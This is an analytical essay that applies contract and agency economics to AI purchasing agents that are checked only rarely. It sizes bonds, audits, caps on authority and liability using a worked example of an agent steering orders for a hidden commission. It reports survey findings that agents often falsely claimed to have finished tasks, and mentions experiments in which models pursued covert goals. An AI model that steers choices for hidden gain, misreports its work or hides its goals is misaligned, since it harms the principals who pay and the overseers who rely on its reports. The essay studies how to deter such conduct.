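# Bonds and limited authority for AI agents that are rarely checked

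## What is the problem with an agent that is rarely checked?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that can answer questions and also take actions such as placing orders, sending messages and running programs. Economists call a person or firm that delegates a task the principal, and the party that acts for it the agent. A problem arises when the two have different interests and the principal cannot see everything the agent does. Economists call the unseen conduct hidden action and the resulting problem moral hazard. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) opens with Adam Smith's complaint of 1776 that company directors, who manage other people's money, will not watch over it as carefully as partners watch over their own.

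*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes the standard model of hidden action, in which an agent picks one of several actions, each at some cost to itself. The action determines only how likely each outcome is. The principal receives the value of the outcome but never observes the action, so any payment has to depend on the outcome alone. In the worked example, moderate effort yields a reward of 1 or 7 with equal probability, while greater effort yields 7 five times in six and 1 otherwise. A reward of 1 is three times as likely after moderate effort as after greater effort, so a principal who receives it has grounds for suspicion. She has no proof, because greater effort sometimes yields 1 too.

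### A purchasing agent with a hidden commission

Suppose the principal is a firm whose AI agent makes 100 purchases a month. For each purchase, the agent can choose the supplier that serves the principal best or steer the order to a worse one that pays a $50 commission to the agent's provider, the company that supplies the agent. The principal does not know about the commission. A steered order costs the principal $100, through a higher price or poorer goods. At the end of the month, the principal receives a summary and audits each purchase with a 5% chance, chosen at random. An audit always reveals steering.

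Over one month, misconduct can therefore earn the provider up to $5,000 and cost the principal up to $10,000 before anyone checks. These maximums are the exposure for that month. If audits occur independently of one another, the probabilities that misconduct goes undetected are as follows.

| Orders steered in the month | Provider's gain | Principal's loss | Chance that the audits find nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
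| 1 | $50 | $100 | 95% |
| 10 | $500 | $1,000 | 60% |
| 50 | $2,500 | $5,000 | 8% |
| 100 | $5,000 | $10,000 | 0.6% |

When the agent steers every order, as in the last row, the audits are almost certain to catch some steering, but they catch only about five of the hundred orders. If the provider's only penalty is to return the commission on those five, it keeps $4,750 on average. Catching an agent does little unless the penalty is larger than the commission on the audited orders, and how much larger it must be determines the size of the bond.

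### Three costs of delegation

Jensen and Meckling define agency costs as the sum of monitoring costs, bonding costs and residual loss. Monitoring costs are what the principal spends to control the agent's behavior, including through budget restrictions, pay policies and operating rules as well as observation. Bonding costs are what the agent spends to guarantee that it will not harm the principal, or that the principal will receive compensation if it does. Residual loss is the harm that remains after both sides have spent as much on monitoring and bonding as is worthwhile.

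Bonding in this sense includes more than a cash deposit. Jensen and Meckling list audited accounts, explicit bonding against malfeasance and contractual limits on a manager's power to decide. They add that these limits are costly because, in preventing some harmful actions, they also prevent the manager from taking some profitable opportunities. Similarly, a purchasing agent that may use only approved suppliers will miss some bargains.

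It is sensible to accept some residual loss. Suppose that checking a purchase in the example takes $30 of staff time, so five audits cost $150 a month and auditing all 100 purchases costs $3,000. If the provider steers ten orders under the light regime, the principal loses $1,000. Full auditing would cost another $2,850 and save at most $1,000, so the principal does better to accept the steering unless it can find a cheaper way to reduce it. Jensen and Meckling argue that calling an agency relationship wasteful merely because agency costs exist is like comparing a world where iron ore is scarce with one where it is free.

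Their model also gives a reason for optimism, but it applies less well to AI agents. An owner-manager who sells shares in his firm bears the agency costs himself, because buyers foresee his future perks and pay less for the shares. He therefore has a motive to accept monitoring or post a bond voluntarily. But the argument holds only if buyers estimate the damage correctly on average. A principal that has never heard of the $50 commission will not pay less for the purchasing agent because of it, so the agent's provider gains nothing by offering a bond until the principal suspects such a problem.

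### Late reviews and summary reviews

The month-end review in the example is weak for two reasons, and each needs its own remedy.

The check comes late. An order that the agent steers on the 2nd of the month goes unexamined for four weeks, and the agent can steer dozens more in that time. By the time of the review, the principal may have used the goods and the provider may have spent the money.

The summary is also aggregated, giving total spending, the number of orders and perhaps an average delivery time. Ten steered orders cost the principal $1,000, but in a monthly total that can look the same as a rise in material prices.

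Fixing the delay would not fix the lack of detail, or vice versa. If the principal received a complete log of every order and rejected quotation, but only on the last day of the month, it could identify each steered purchase, but by then it could have lost up to $10,000. A running total updated every hour would remove the delay but would not let the principal identify a particular steered order. Reading the full log as it grows would solve both problems, but would take up the attention that the principal hoped to save by using an agent. The 5% audit is a compromise that provides detail on about five orders and totals for the other 95.

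It also matters who writes the summary. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, point out that a supervisor who receives only an AI agent's output lacks most of what lay behind it. The supervisor may never see the agent's reasoning or the material in its context window (the limited stretch of text a model can take into account at once), and an explanation of a decision is typically reconstructed after the fact. If the purchasing agent drafts its own monthly report, the principal is relying on the party whose conduct is in doubt.

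### How often people check

Most of the evidence on supervision comes from programming, where agents spread first. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, draws on millions of interactions with the company's models, many through its coding agent, Claude Code. It measures the length of turns, where a turn runs from a user's instruction until the agent stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

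Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic interprets both trends as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in, though it acknowledges that part of the change may come from people adjusting a default setting that requires approval. This interpretation is plausible for a user at the keyboard, but a principal that only reads a summary at the end of the month can't step in while the agent is working.

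*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides a check that does not rely on a vendor's own records. It covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had opted into public logging. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes, broadly in line with Anthropic's figures. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns, and after roughly 46% of prompts they pushed back with corrections, rejections or reports of failure. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, which conflicts with Anthropic's finding that it did so more often than people interrupted it. The samples may differ because the *SWE-chat* volunteers are early adopters, but a principal would be unwise to count on the agent to ask when it is unsure.

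So people who work alongside an agent check it at short intervals, but the agent can take many actions between checks. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, each prompt set off around ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). Choosing a supplier looks like an execution decision, since the principal says what it needs and the agent decides where to buy it. The study also leaves out non-interactive use, in which nobody exchanges prompts with the agent. Anthropic describes that use as a substantial share of activity, and it is the kind most like a month of unattended purchasing.

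Developers also tend to examine results more closely than conduct. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. While 57% said they watched the output and intervened when necessary, 64% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a privileged command or reading a sensitive file, without close review. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did. The share who often approved some type of action without close review was almost as high, at 61%, among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code. Similarly, a principal might inspect every delivery a purchasing agent arranges but never ask which suppliers the agent passed over. In addition, 41% of respondents said agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken, which suggests that summaries agents write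 of their own work may be unreliable. These findings are self-reported, and Wu and colleagues did not design the sample to be representative.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to purchasing. Software engineering made up nearly half of the agent actions that Anthropic sampled from outside customers' systems, and e-commerce made up no more than a few percent. Anthropic notes that code is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before they release it. Even so, there was some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and only 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, since the classifier sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Agents in trade may well be supervised less, but these studies did not measure that.

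### The system and its provider

In the example, the AI system makes the choice, but the provider gets the $50 and the system receives nothing. Economic theory mostly assumes that the person who chooses is also the one who profits, as with a human purchasing clerk who takes bribes.

Dütting and colleagues observe that AI companies now usually charge by subscription or by the token, the small unit of text that a model processes. Under a flat subscription, the provider's fee is the same whichever supplier the agent picks, so the commission is the only part of its income that depends on the choice. A large enough penalty would outweigh the commission, and the provider could respond by changing the agent's instructions, its training or the filters on its output.

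The system's own "interest" is much harder to identify. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, argue that although AI agents are built to optimise, nobody can be sure what they are optimising. They mention that an agent buying on someone's behalf could systematically favour certain marketplaces, or that a third party could manipulate its choices. This can happen without the provider deciding on it, and a provider that cannot find the cause may keep paying penalties while the steering continues.

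Hadfield and Koh note that most people dislike work, whereas a designer could in principle build an AI agent with no inclination to shirk, which would make monitoring against shirking unnecessary. Moral hazard could still arise from the provider's desire for a commission, and Hadfield and Koh themselves doubt that designers can reliably instil the goals they intend. Rauba and colleagues are more pessimistic and cite experiments in which models pursued covert goals of their own. Whether a model responds to money at stake is an empirical question, separate from whether its provider does.

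A principal that cannot check more often, or in more detail, has four main instruments for limiting the damage:

- A bond is something of value that the provider deposits in advance and forfeits if an audit finds steering.
- A profit share pays the provider a fixed fraction of the measured gain that the agent produces, so that a bad purchase also lowers the provider's income.
- A guarantee is a third party's promise to pay the principal if the agent causes a loss or fails to perform.
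- A cap on authority, or bounded delegation, leaves the agent free to choose only within limits on amount, scope, time or kind of action.

The first three work by moving money, so they depend on someone who has money to lose and the power to change what the agent does. A cap that the purchasing software enforces does not depend on such a person. If the agent can place only 20 orders before the next review, the principal can lose at most $2,000 to steering in that time, whatever the reason for the steering.

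## How large must a bond be?

A bond deters steering if the provider expects to lose at least as much from it as it gains. Let g stand for the gain from one act of misconduct, p for the detection probability and B for the bond. If the provider keeps the gain even when an audit finds the steered order, cheating once brings in g and costs pB on average. The bond therefore deters a single act when

pB ≥ g, which is the same as B ≥ g/p.

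In the example, g is $50 and p is 5%, so the bond must be at least $1,000. That is twenty times the commission, because audits find only one steered order in twenty. The required bond is proportional to the commission, so if a supplier offers $500 to win one order, the bond must be at least $10,000. If the contract also makes the provider hand back the commission on any steered order that an audit finds, the bond for the $50 commission can fall to $950.

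The formula treats a 5% chance of losing $1,000 as equivalent to a certain loss of $50. Many providers would dislike the gamble more, so a somewhat smaller bond would deter them.

*Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (Dickens, Katz and colleagues, 1989) derives the same condition for employees. In its model, a worker gains 1 by shirking, the employer notices with probability p, and the worker stays honest if the bond is at least 1/p. The employer returns the bond to every worker it does not catch, so a larger bond costs it nothing. The employer's best policy is to pay the ordinary wage, spend nothing on monitoring, and demand a bond large enough to deter shirking even though day-to-day management reveals little of it.

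### Cheating many times before one review

The $1,000 bond is large enough for one steered order, but the agent places 100 orders before the review and the provider can lose the bond only once. The chance that audits find at least one of k steered orders is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the expression that Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, uses for a repeat offender's chance of at least one conviction. Suppose that any detection costs the provider the whole bond. Steering k orders then pays when

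kg > B[1 − (1 − p)ᵏ].

The left side grows by $50 with each steered order, but the right side cannot exceed B. With a $1,000 bond, a provider that steers all 100 orders earns $5,000 and loses $994 on average, for a net gain of about $4,000. The table gives the smallest bond that makes each amount of steering unprofitable.

| Orders steered | Provider's gain | Chance that audits find at least one | Smallest bond that deters |
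|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | 5% | $1,000 |
| 10 | $500 | 40% | $1,246 |
| 50 | $2,500 | 92% | $2,708 |
| 100 | $5,000 | 99.4% | $5,030 |

The provider can choose any row, so the principal needs the bond in the last one, about $5,030. In general, the bond must exceed both g/p and the total gain available before the review. g/p is larger when the period has only a few orders, but with 100 orders the total gain, which is the provider's exposure of $5,000, is larger.

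Once exposure determines the size of the bond, more auditing does little to reduce it. Doubling the audit rate to 10% would lower the required bond by only about $30, because audits already find something almost every time the agent steers on a large scale. The bond could fall to $2,708 if the agent placed 50 orders between reviews instead of 100, but it would need to be about $10,000 if the agent placed 200. This is one reason to combine a bond with a cap on authority.

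A bond that is too small can also push the provider towards cheating on a large scale. With a $2,000 bond, the provider loses money on average if it steers up to 32 orders and makes money if it steers 33 or more. Steering all 100 makes it about $3,000. A principal who sets the bond at $2,000 may therefore see no steering for a while and then lose the full $10,000 in one month.

Deterrence and compensation require bonds of different sizes. The $5,030 bond is large enough to deter steering because the provider earns only half of what the principal loses. If steering happens anyway, the bond covers only about half of the principal's $10,000 loss.

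### Keeping the next act deterred

Stigler argues that worse offences must carry harsher punishments, because a thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. Economists call a penalty's effect on each further offence marginal deterrence, and a bond that the provider loses all at once creates less and less of it.

After k steered orders, one more adds only pB(1 − p)ᵏ to the expected penalty, because it matters only if the audits miss all the earlier ones. Under the $5,030 bond, the first steered order adds about $252, and the 33rd adds less than the $50 commission. The bond still deters a provider that plans the whole month in advance, since every plan that involves steering at best breaks even. But it does not deter a provider that has already steered 32 orders from steering more.

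A provider could end up in that position without choosing to cheat. Suppose a software fault, or manipulation by a supplier, makes the agent steer 40 orders before the provider notices. The provider then already has an 87% chance of losing the bond. Letting the agent steer the other 60 orders would bring in another $3,000 and add only about $617 to the expected loss. A provider that cared only about money would wait until after the review to fix the problem.

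The remedy is a separate forfeit for each violation. If the provider loses $1,000 for every steered order that an audit finds, each steered order costs it $50 on average, whatever happened to the others. With any forfeit above $1,000, the provider would lose money on average by steering another order. The provider with the faulty software would then save money by fixing it at once.

To deter every act, however, separate forfeits require roughly twice the deposit of a single all-or-nothing bond. If the agent steers every order, audits find five on average but sometimes eight or nine. A $5,000 deposit runs out after the fifth forfeit, so the agent loses $4,145 on average and makes a profit of $855. A $10,000 deposit reduces that profit to about $18, which a slightly larger forfeit would remove.

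The forfeit should also depend on the size of the commission. Stigler points out that frequent offenders are more likely to be convicted, so criminals have a strong incentive to make a few attempts at very large sums. A provider facing a flat forfeit of $1,000 could wait for one order with a $2,000 commission, steer it, and profit even if an audit were certain to find the steering. A forfeit of at least twenty times the commission would prevent this. So would auditing every large order and charging more than the commission if the audit finds steering.

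### Higher pay instead of a deposit

Deposits are not the only way to give someone something to lose. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, considered how a government could stop police officers and other enforcers from taking bribes. Olken (2017), in *Corruption Lecture*, presents the core of their model. An enforcer earns a wage w and could earn v elsewhere. If she takes a bribe b, there is a probability p that her employer finds out, in which case she ends up with v. Otherwise she has both the wage and the bribe. Honesty pays when

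p(w − v) ≥ (1 − p)b.

If the bribe is $50 and the chance of detection is 5%, the enforcer's wage must be $950 higher than what she could earn elsewhere. This equals the smaller of the two bonds for a single order, because in this model she loses the bribe when her employer finds out.

A premium of that size is expensive, so Becker and Stigler suggest recovering it through an entrance fee. The fee is in effect a bond, because the enforcer pays it to get the job and earns it back through higher wages as long as she stays honest.

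Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, study employers who pay the premium and charge no fee. In their model, a worker does not shirk if q(V_E − V_U) ≥ e, where q is the rate at which the employer detects shirking, V_E is the value of having the job, V_U is the value of being unemployed, and e is the effort saved by shirking. This is the bond condition with V_E − V_U, the value of keeping the job, in place of B. The wage needed to prevent shirking is higher if detection is less likely, if the worker gives less weight to the future, or if the worker is likely to leave soon anyway.

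In the purchasing example, the monthly premium needed to replace the $5,030 bond depends heavily on how long the contract is expected to last. Suppose the principal ends the contract whenever an audit finds steering, and that each month there is also a 10% chance that it ends for an unrelated reason. An honest provider can then expect nine more months of fees after the current one. Ignoring interest, each month's fee must be about $559 more than the provider could earn from another customer. If the chance of ending for an unrelated reason is 2%, the provider can expect 49 more months, and the premium falls to about $103.

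A bond returns to an honest provider at no cost to the principal, but the principal pays a premium every month for honest service and gets none of it back. A premium also works only if losing the contract would leave the provider worse off. Shapiro and Stiglitz show that no wage would prevent shirking if a dismissed worker could immediately find an equally good job. In their model, all firms pay the premium and therefore hire fewer people, and the resulting unemployment makes dismissal costly. A provider with other customers waiting to pay the same fee would lose little if one customer left, unless the others learned why.

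Deferred pay is a compromise between the two. Lazear (1979, 1981) argued that employers may let wages rise with age even when productivity does not, because workers who expect generous pay later are reluctant to risk their jobs by shirking. The principal in the example could similarly withhold $500 of the provider's fee each month and release the total at the end of an honest contract. But the fund would take eleven months to reach $5,030, and in the first month the provider would have $500 at stake against a possible gain of $5,000. Shapiro and Stiglitz add that deferred pay is effectively a bond and gives the employer a reason to dismiss workers just before it falls due.

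### Why firms monitor so much

Firms do a great deal of monitoring, although they should do very little if large bonds are free and monitoring is expensive. Dickens and colleagues set out to explain this. In 1983, about 7% of American private-sector workers outside agriculture were supervisors or inspectors, even on a fairly narrow definition, and businesses spent roughly $12 billion a year on security. Many firms checked every expense claim when they could have checked a few and punished cheats severely. Even so, estimates of what employees stole ranged from $15 billion to $56 billion a year.

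Frequent-flyer schemes were an especially clear case. Employees could choose flights to collect rewards for themselves while the firm paid for the ticket, much like a purchasing agent choosing a supplier for the commission. Experts estimated that firms could save up to $3 billion a year by recovering the rewards. Most major companies had given up trying to recover them, and Dickens and colleagues found none that had announced spot checks with heavy penalties.

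Monitoring affects more than theft. *Cleaning House* studied 392 restaurants belonging to five firms and found that theft fell and productivity rose after the restaurants adopted software that monitored staff for theft. An audit of a purchasing agent can likewise reveal honest mistakes, such as an outdated price list, that a bond would not correct. Dickens and colleagues acknowledge that supervisors also help to organise production, but they doubt that this explains checks such as reviewing every expense claim. They therefore look for reasons why firms cannot use large bonds.

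### Wrongful forfeits

An auditor can mistake an honest purchase for a steered one, perhaps because the agent had a good reason to prefer a more expensive supplier. If this happens in 1% of audits of honest orders, an honest provider has a 4.9% chance each month of losing the $5,030 bond, which costs it $245 a month on average. It would want to raise its fee by at least that much. With separate forfeits of $1,000, the same error rate would cost it only $50 a month.

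Errors also weaken the incentive to be honest. Stigler notes that convicting innocent people encourages crime, since staying honest no longer protects a person from punishment. The 4.9% risk narrows the gap between what honest and dishonest providers expect to lose, so the bond has to rise from $5,030 to about $5,290 to deter a provider from steering every order.

Dickens and colleagues doubt that firms monitor heavily to protect honest workers from being penalised by mistake. They cite theoretical work showing that a firm needs almost no monitoring if it has reasonably accurate, though imperfect, tests and can impose large penalties, even when workers dislike risk. They also observe that workers strenuously objected to more accurate monitoring by computer, which would be odd if its main purpose were to protect them.

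Their theoretical point depends on the firm having an accurate test, and steering is easier to test for in some cases than in others. A record showing that a supplier paid the provider a commission leaves much less room for error than an auditor's opinion that another supplier would have been better. A sensible contract would require evidence of a commission before the provider loses a large sum, and treat a questionable purchase only as grounds for a closer look.

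### Who keeps a forfeited bond

Someone who can keep a bond has a reason to allege misconduct. Shapiro and Stiglitz consider this a more fundamental problem than workers' lack of wealth, because outsiders usually find it even harder than the employer to observe a worker's effort. In the example, a principal who falsely accused the provider of steering one order would gain $5,030.

The usual reply is to place the bond in escrow, where a neutral third party holds the money and releases it only under agreed conditions. The principal then can't take the money on its own. But someone still has to decide whether the agent steered an order, and if the third party accepts the principal's word, the principal can still get the money by making a false accusation.

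Another safeguard is to give forfeited money to somebody else, as baseball teams do when they fine players and donate the proceeds to charity. Dickens and colleagues argue that this does not solve the problem either, because an employer who gains nothing from a forfeit can still threaten one to make a worker accept lower pay or worse conditions. They suggest that few people would entrust $10,000 to someone who could ask them for favours, even if that person could only give the money away.

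A purchasing agent's provider may be easier than an employee to protect from false claims on a bond, because an arbitrator can read quotations, invoices and payment records months later but cannot observe a worker's past effort. The parties could have an outside auditor examine orders drawn by lot, so that the principal never decides whether to bring an accusation. They could also agree that the principal receives only its proven loss, such as $100 for a steered order, and that the rest of the forfeited bond goes elsewhere, so that the principal does not profit. The provider would still depend on the auditor's honesty, and on the principal not having privately agreed to share the proceeds.

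It is unclear how often fear of dishonest employers keeps bonds small. Dickens and colleagues reason that if it often did, workers would trust large firms with established reputations to hold bigger bonds, and those firms could pay lower wages. In fact, large firms pay more. Reputation is also a limited safeguard because a prospective employee often cannot tell whether an employer's past dismissals were justified, as Shapiro and Stiglitz point out.

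### The cost of capital

A provider cannot use money it has on deposit. If its capital costs 10% a year more than the deposit earns, a $5,030 bond costs about $42 a month. That is modest for one customer, but a provider with a thousand such customers would need to set aside about $5 million.

This cost changes the conclusion that a principal should hardly monitor at all. The table compares audit rates for the purchasing agent, again assuming that each audit costs $30 in staff time and that the provider forfeits the whole bond if an audit finds any steering.

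| Chance of auditing each purchase | Monthly cost of audits | Bond required | Monthly cost of capital | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $3 | $52,500 | $438 | $441 |
| 1% | $30 | $7,890 | $66 | $96 |
| 5% | $150 | $5,030 | $42 | $192 |
| 20% | $600 | $5,000 | $42 | $642 |

Among these options, auditing about one purchase a month is cheapest. Auditing less would save a few dollars of staff time but require a far larger bond. Auditing more would barely reduce the bond, because the $5,000 exposure remains. The cost of capital is therefore a reason for a principal to do some monitoring, but it doesn't explain why firms check every expense claim.

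Some people cannot afford to post a bond, and the same may be true of a small AI provider. Dickens and colleagues accept that few workers could post a large bond, but they ask why firms do not take whatever a new employee can afford. Most workers have some savings, yet up-front bonds are rare.

### Legal limits and fairness

Dickens and colleagues find two explanations more convincing, one legal and one social. As they describe the law in 1989, American and English courts refused to enforce contract terms that made a party pay more for a breach than the harm it caused. Deterring breaches that are rarely detected requires such terms. For example, a $5,030 forfeit for a steered order that cost the principal $100 is about fifty times the loss. Courts did not usually treat dismissal as a penalty of this kind, even if the worker lost valuable seniority. This may help explain why employers rely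 on good wages and the threat of dismissal.

The parties might reduce the legal risk by describing the forfeit of $1,000 per detected order in the contract as a cautious estimate of the actual damage. If audits find only one steered order in twenty, each one they find represents twenty on average, which together cost the principal $2,000, twice the forfeit. A court might not accept this, particularly if the provider could show that the agent had steered only one order. The all-or-nothing bond would be harder to defend, because the provider would lose the same amount for one steered order as for a hundred.

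The social explanation is that people think it unfair to punish someone far more severely than the offence deserves. Managers may decline to impose such a penalty, and innocent employees may resent working under it and put in less effort. Dickens and colleagues suspect that this matters most in practice. They also admit a weakness in the legal explanation. Labour disputes over penalty clauses were rare, but one would expect many if the rule often constrained employers.

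Resentment among employees is probably less of an obstacle when one firm buys a service from another. Dickens and colleagues contrast employment with the rental of cars, bicycles and video cassettes, where firms commonly take deposits. They attribute this partly to the difficulty of refusing future business to a customer who misuses the goods. A landlord can credibly threaten not to renew a lease, and often charges less than the market rent to keep a tenant loyal. An AI provider that can easily replace a lost customer resembles a bicycle-rental customer, so deposits are more promising for AI agents than their rarity in employment would suggest, though the legal limits would still apply.

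### Staking and slashing

Several proposals for markets of AI agents include bonds, using the terms staking and slashing. Staking usually means placing a digital asset under the control of a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Slashing means taking some or all of that asset after a violation. The program holds the asset in escrow, and neither side can use pressure to get it released early.

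The Delegation Risk Framework's *Incentive Patterns*, an undated collection of designs, gives the most detailed procedure. An agent deposits a bond in escrow and in return is allowed to take certain actions, such as making trades. A minor violation costs it 10% of the bond, a moderate one 30%, a major one 50% and a critical one, including deception, 100%. The agent can appeal to an independent arbitrator, and further deductions are paused during the appeal. If the agent completes the agreed period, it gets back what remains of the bond plus a small reward.

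These percentages do not depend on the chance of detection or on how much the agent could gain. In the example, a 10% penalty on the $5,030 bond is $503. With a 5% chance of detection, that costs the provider about $25 on average, less than the $50 commission. A 30% penalty costs about $75 on average and would deter a single steered order. Whoever classified steering as minor or moderate would therefore decide whether the scheme worked, and these figures would need recalculating whenever the frequency of audits changed.

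The designs also list some of the risks, including wrongful slashing, agents that avoid any task requiring a bond, and the use of multiple identities. An operator whose agent loses its reputation can register a new agent. If the bond is money, the new agent must post a new bond, so changing identity does not recover the lost money. But the document's example uses a bond of 1,000 reputation points, which would be a weak deterrent if a new identity started with enough points to post another bond.

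In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) propose an economy in which agents from different owners compete for tasks and bear losses through their stakes and reputations. The agents may set budgets and deadlines, but humans set the minimum stakes, so the agents cannot vote to make their own bonds smaller. Ruan and Zhang plan to test the system with 50 to 1,000 agents that share a limited pool of resources. Such an experiment can reveal flaws in the rules, but it does not show that firms trust these agents with their own money.

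*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), an earlier working paper by the same lead author, also includes staking and slashing, and illustrates them with a hypothetical cross-border financial settlement. *AgentCity*'s two authors both work for the NetX Foundation, whose framework relies on its own digital token. The foundation therefore has an interest in seeing such systems adopted, which is another reason to wait for independent results.

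Some of the components already exist. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, describes digital wallets that software can control, payment systems that let software pay for online services, and proposed registries of agents' identities, but concludes that these do not yet form a coherent financial architecture. Blockchains such as Ethereum have used slashing for years. The operators who validate transactions put up a stake and lose part of it if they sign contradictory records. The two signed records prove the offence, so a program can check it without anyone's judgement.

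A blockchain ledger can't prove that an agent steered a purchase. It could record that the agent paid a certain supplier $1,200, but a program would need outside information to determine whether a better offer was available or the supplier had paid a commission. The parties would still need an auditor and someone to hear appeals, as they would with an ordinary escrow account. They would also need to know whose money was at stake, since an AI agent can post a bond only with funds that a person or firm has given it.

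## Who can stand behind an agent that owns nothing?

An AI agent has no money of its own, so when it causes a loss, either someone else pays or the victim isn't compensated. A bond covers losses only up to its amount. The $5,030 bond is large enough to stop the provider from steering orders for a commission, but a purchasing agent can accidentally cause far larger losses.

Suppose the agent has a 1% chance each year of paying $1 million to a fraudster posing as a supplier. The provider could cut that chance to 0.5% by spending $2,000 a year on testing the agent against forged invoices. The testing would prevent an average loss of $5,000 a year, which is well above what it costs. But if the provider has only $5,000 to lose, the testing saves it just $25 a year on average, so it will not pay for the testing.

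Lawyers call a party judgment proof if it cannot pay all it owes for harm. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how such parties behave. Someone with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. Let x be the cost of care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of care, L the loss and y the party's assets. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L. If y is less than L, a party that cares only about its average costs minimises x + p(x)y instead, and takes too little care.

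In the example, testing pays for the provider only if half a percent of its assets is at least $2,000, so it needs at least $400,000 in assets. That is about eighty times the bond, but less than the full $1 million at stake.

A party with little to lose also takes on too many risky activities. Even with testing, the agent costs society an average of $7,000 a year, $2,000 for the tests and $5,000 for the frauds they miss, so it is worth running only if its annual benefit is at least that large. But a provider with $5,000 at stake expects to lose only $50 a year without testing, so it would run the agent for a benefit of $51. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage because the utility has only $100 million to lose.

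These figures assume strict liability, under which the provider owes compensation whenever its agent causes the loss. Under a negligence rule, the provider owes compensation only if it failed to take reasonable care. Testing then removes the liability, so assets of $200,000 are enough to make testing worthwhile. Shavell shows that negligence generally gives stronger incentives to take care for this reason, though they too are inadequate when assets are low enough. A negligence rule also requires a court to judge whether the testing was adequate.

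### The provider and the firm that uses its agent

Four parties could put up money: the provider, the firm that deploys the agent (the principal), a surety that guarantees the provider's debts, and an insurer. The first two are already involved.

| Who pays first | How it can make the agent safer | Who bears the loss in the end | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Changes the agent | The provider, up to its assets or a contractual limit | May have too little to lose |
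| Deploying firm | Limits the agent's authority and reviews its work | The firm, unless it recovers the money from the provider | Often cannot see how the agent works |
| Surety | Screens the provider and demands collateral | The provider, or the surety if the provider cannot repay | May refuse small or new providers |
| Insurer | Links price and cover to precautions | The insurer, which spreads losses across its customers | Weakens care that it cannot observe |

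The provider is usually in the best position to improve the agent, but even a rich provider may have little at stake. In The Korea Herald (2026), Christian Catalini, co-founder of the payments company Lightspark, points out that firms have sold software "as is" for 40 years, disclaiming liability for what the code does. Under such a contract, a provider worth billions has no more reason to test for forged invoices than one with $5,000. A large provider could also run the agent through a subsidiary with few assets. Courts sometimes make the parent company pay in such cases, and Shavell lists this as a possible remedy, but it reduces risk only if the parent can control what the subsidiary does.

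The firm that deploys an agent loses its own money if the agent pays a fraudster, and it may also have to honour deals the agent makes. *The Laws of Robots* (Pagallo, 2013) cites a 1999 American proposal for a uniform statute under which anyone who uses an electronic agent would be bound by its operations, even if no person knew of or reviewed them.

Pagallo objects that this treats software as a mere tool and holds the user responsible for too many of its mistakes. He prefers the approach of the legal scholars Chopra and White, who generally assign the loss from each kind of error to whoever could avoid it most cheaply. If the firm asks for 1,000 valves when it needs 100, the firm should pay. If the agent wrongly infers that the firm would accept second-hand valves, whoever designs and operates the agent should pay. If the agent malfunctions and offers $10,000 for a $10 valve, the supplier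 should bear the loss, because it should have noticed the error. A purchasing contract could divide losses the same way, but the parties would need detailed logs to tell which kind of error had occurred.

### A surety expects repayment

Building contractors often need a surety's guarantee before they can start work. The trade calls the party that the surety backs "the principal", which in the purchasing example would be the provider. Insurance Journal's *Understanding the Claim Process for Bonds vs. Insurance* (2021) explains that the surety investigates a claim, pays if it is valid, and then expects the principal to reimburse it, possibly with expenses. HUB International, an insurance broker, therefore describes the surety's premium as a fee for extending credit.

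Because the provider ultimately bears the loss, a guarantee can deter misconduct as well as a cash deposit does, and it may be cheaper. At the 10% cost of capital assumed earlier, a $5,030 deposit costs about $503 a year. If a surety charged 2% of the amount guaranteed, the provider would pay about $101, and would still owe the full $5,030 if an audit caught it steering.

The right to reimbursement is worth only as much as the provider can pay. A surety that guaranteed $1 million for a provider with $5,000 would bear nearly all of a large loss, so sureties are careful about whom they back. The Arizona Department of Transportation's *Importance Of Surety Bonds* (2019) describes how sureties examine a contractor's finances and construction expertise before issuing a bond, and expect little loss when they do issue one. According to BusinessMirror's *The difference between a surety bond and an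 insurance policy* (2021), sureties may also require collateral, such as real estate or shares, or the signatures of solvent guarantors.

With $400,000 in collateral, the provider would have enough at stake to make testing worthwhile. If it posted less, the surety would have its own reason to check that the provider tests the agent. A surety's refusal to issue the bond would also be a useful warning to the deploying firm, although it might only mean that the provider is new. A builder can show a surety years of completed projects, but few AI providers have a comparable record of agents spending customers' money.

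### An insurer expects losses

An insurer predicts losses and spreads their cost across its customers through premiums, while a surety expects the party it backs to either perform or repay it. WCS Law's *The Distinction Between Suretyship and Insurance* draws this contrast from a 2013 Connecticut case.

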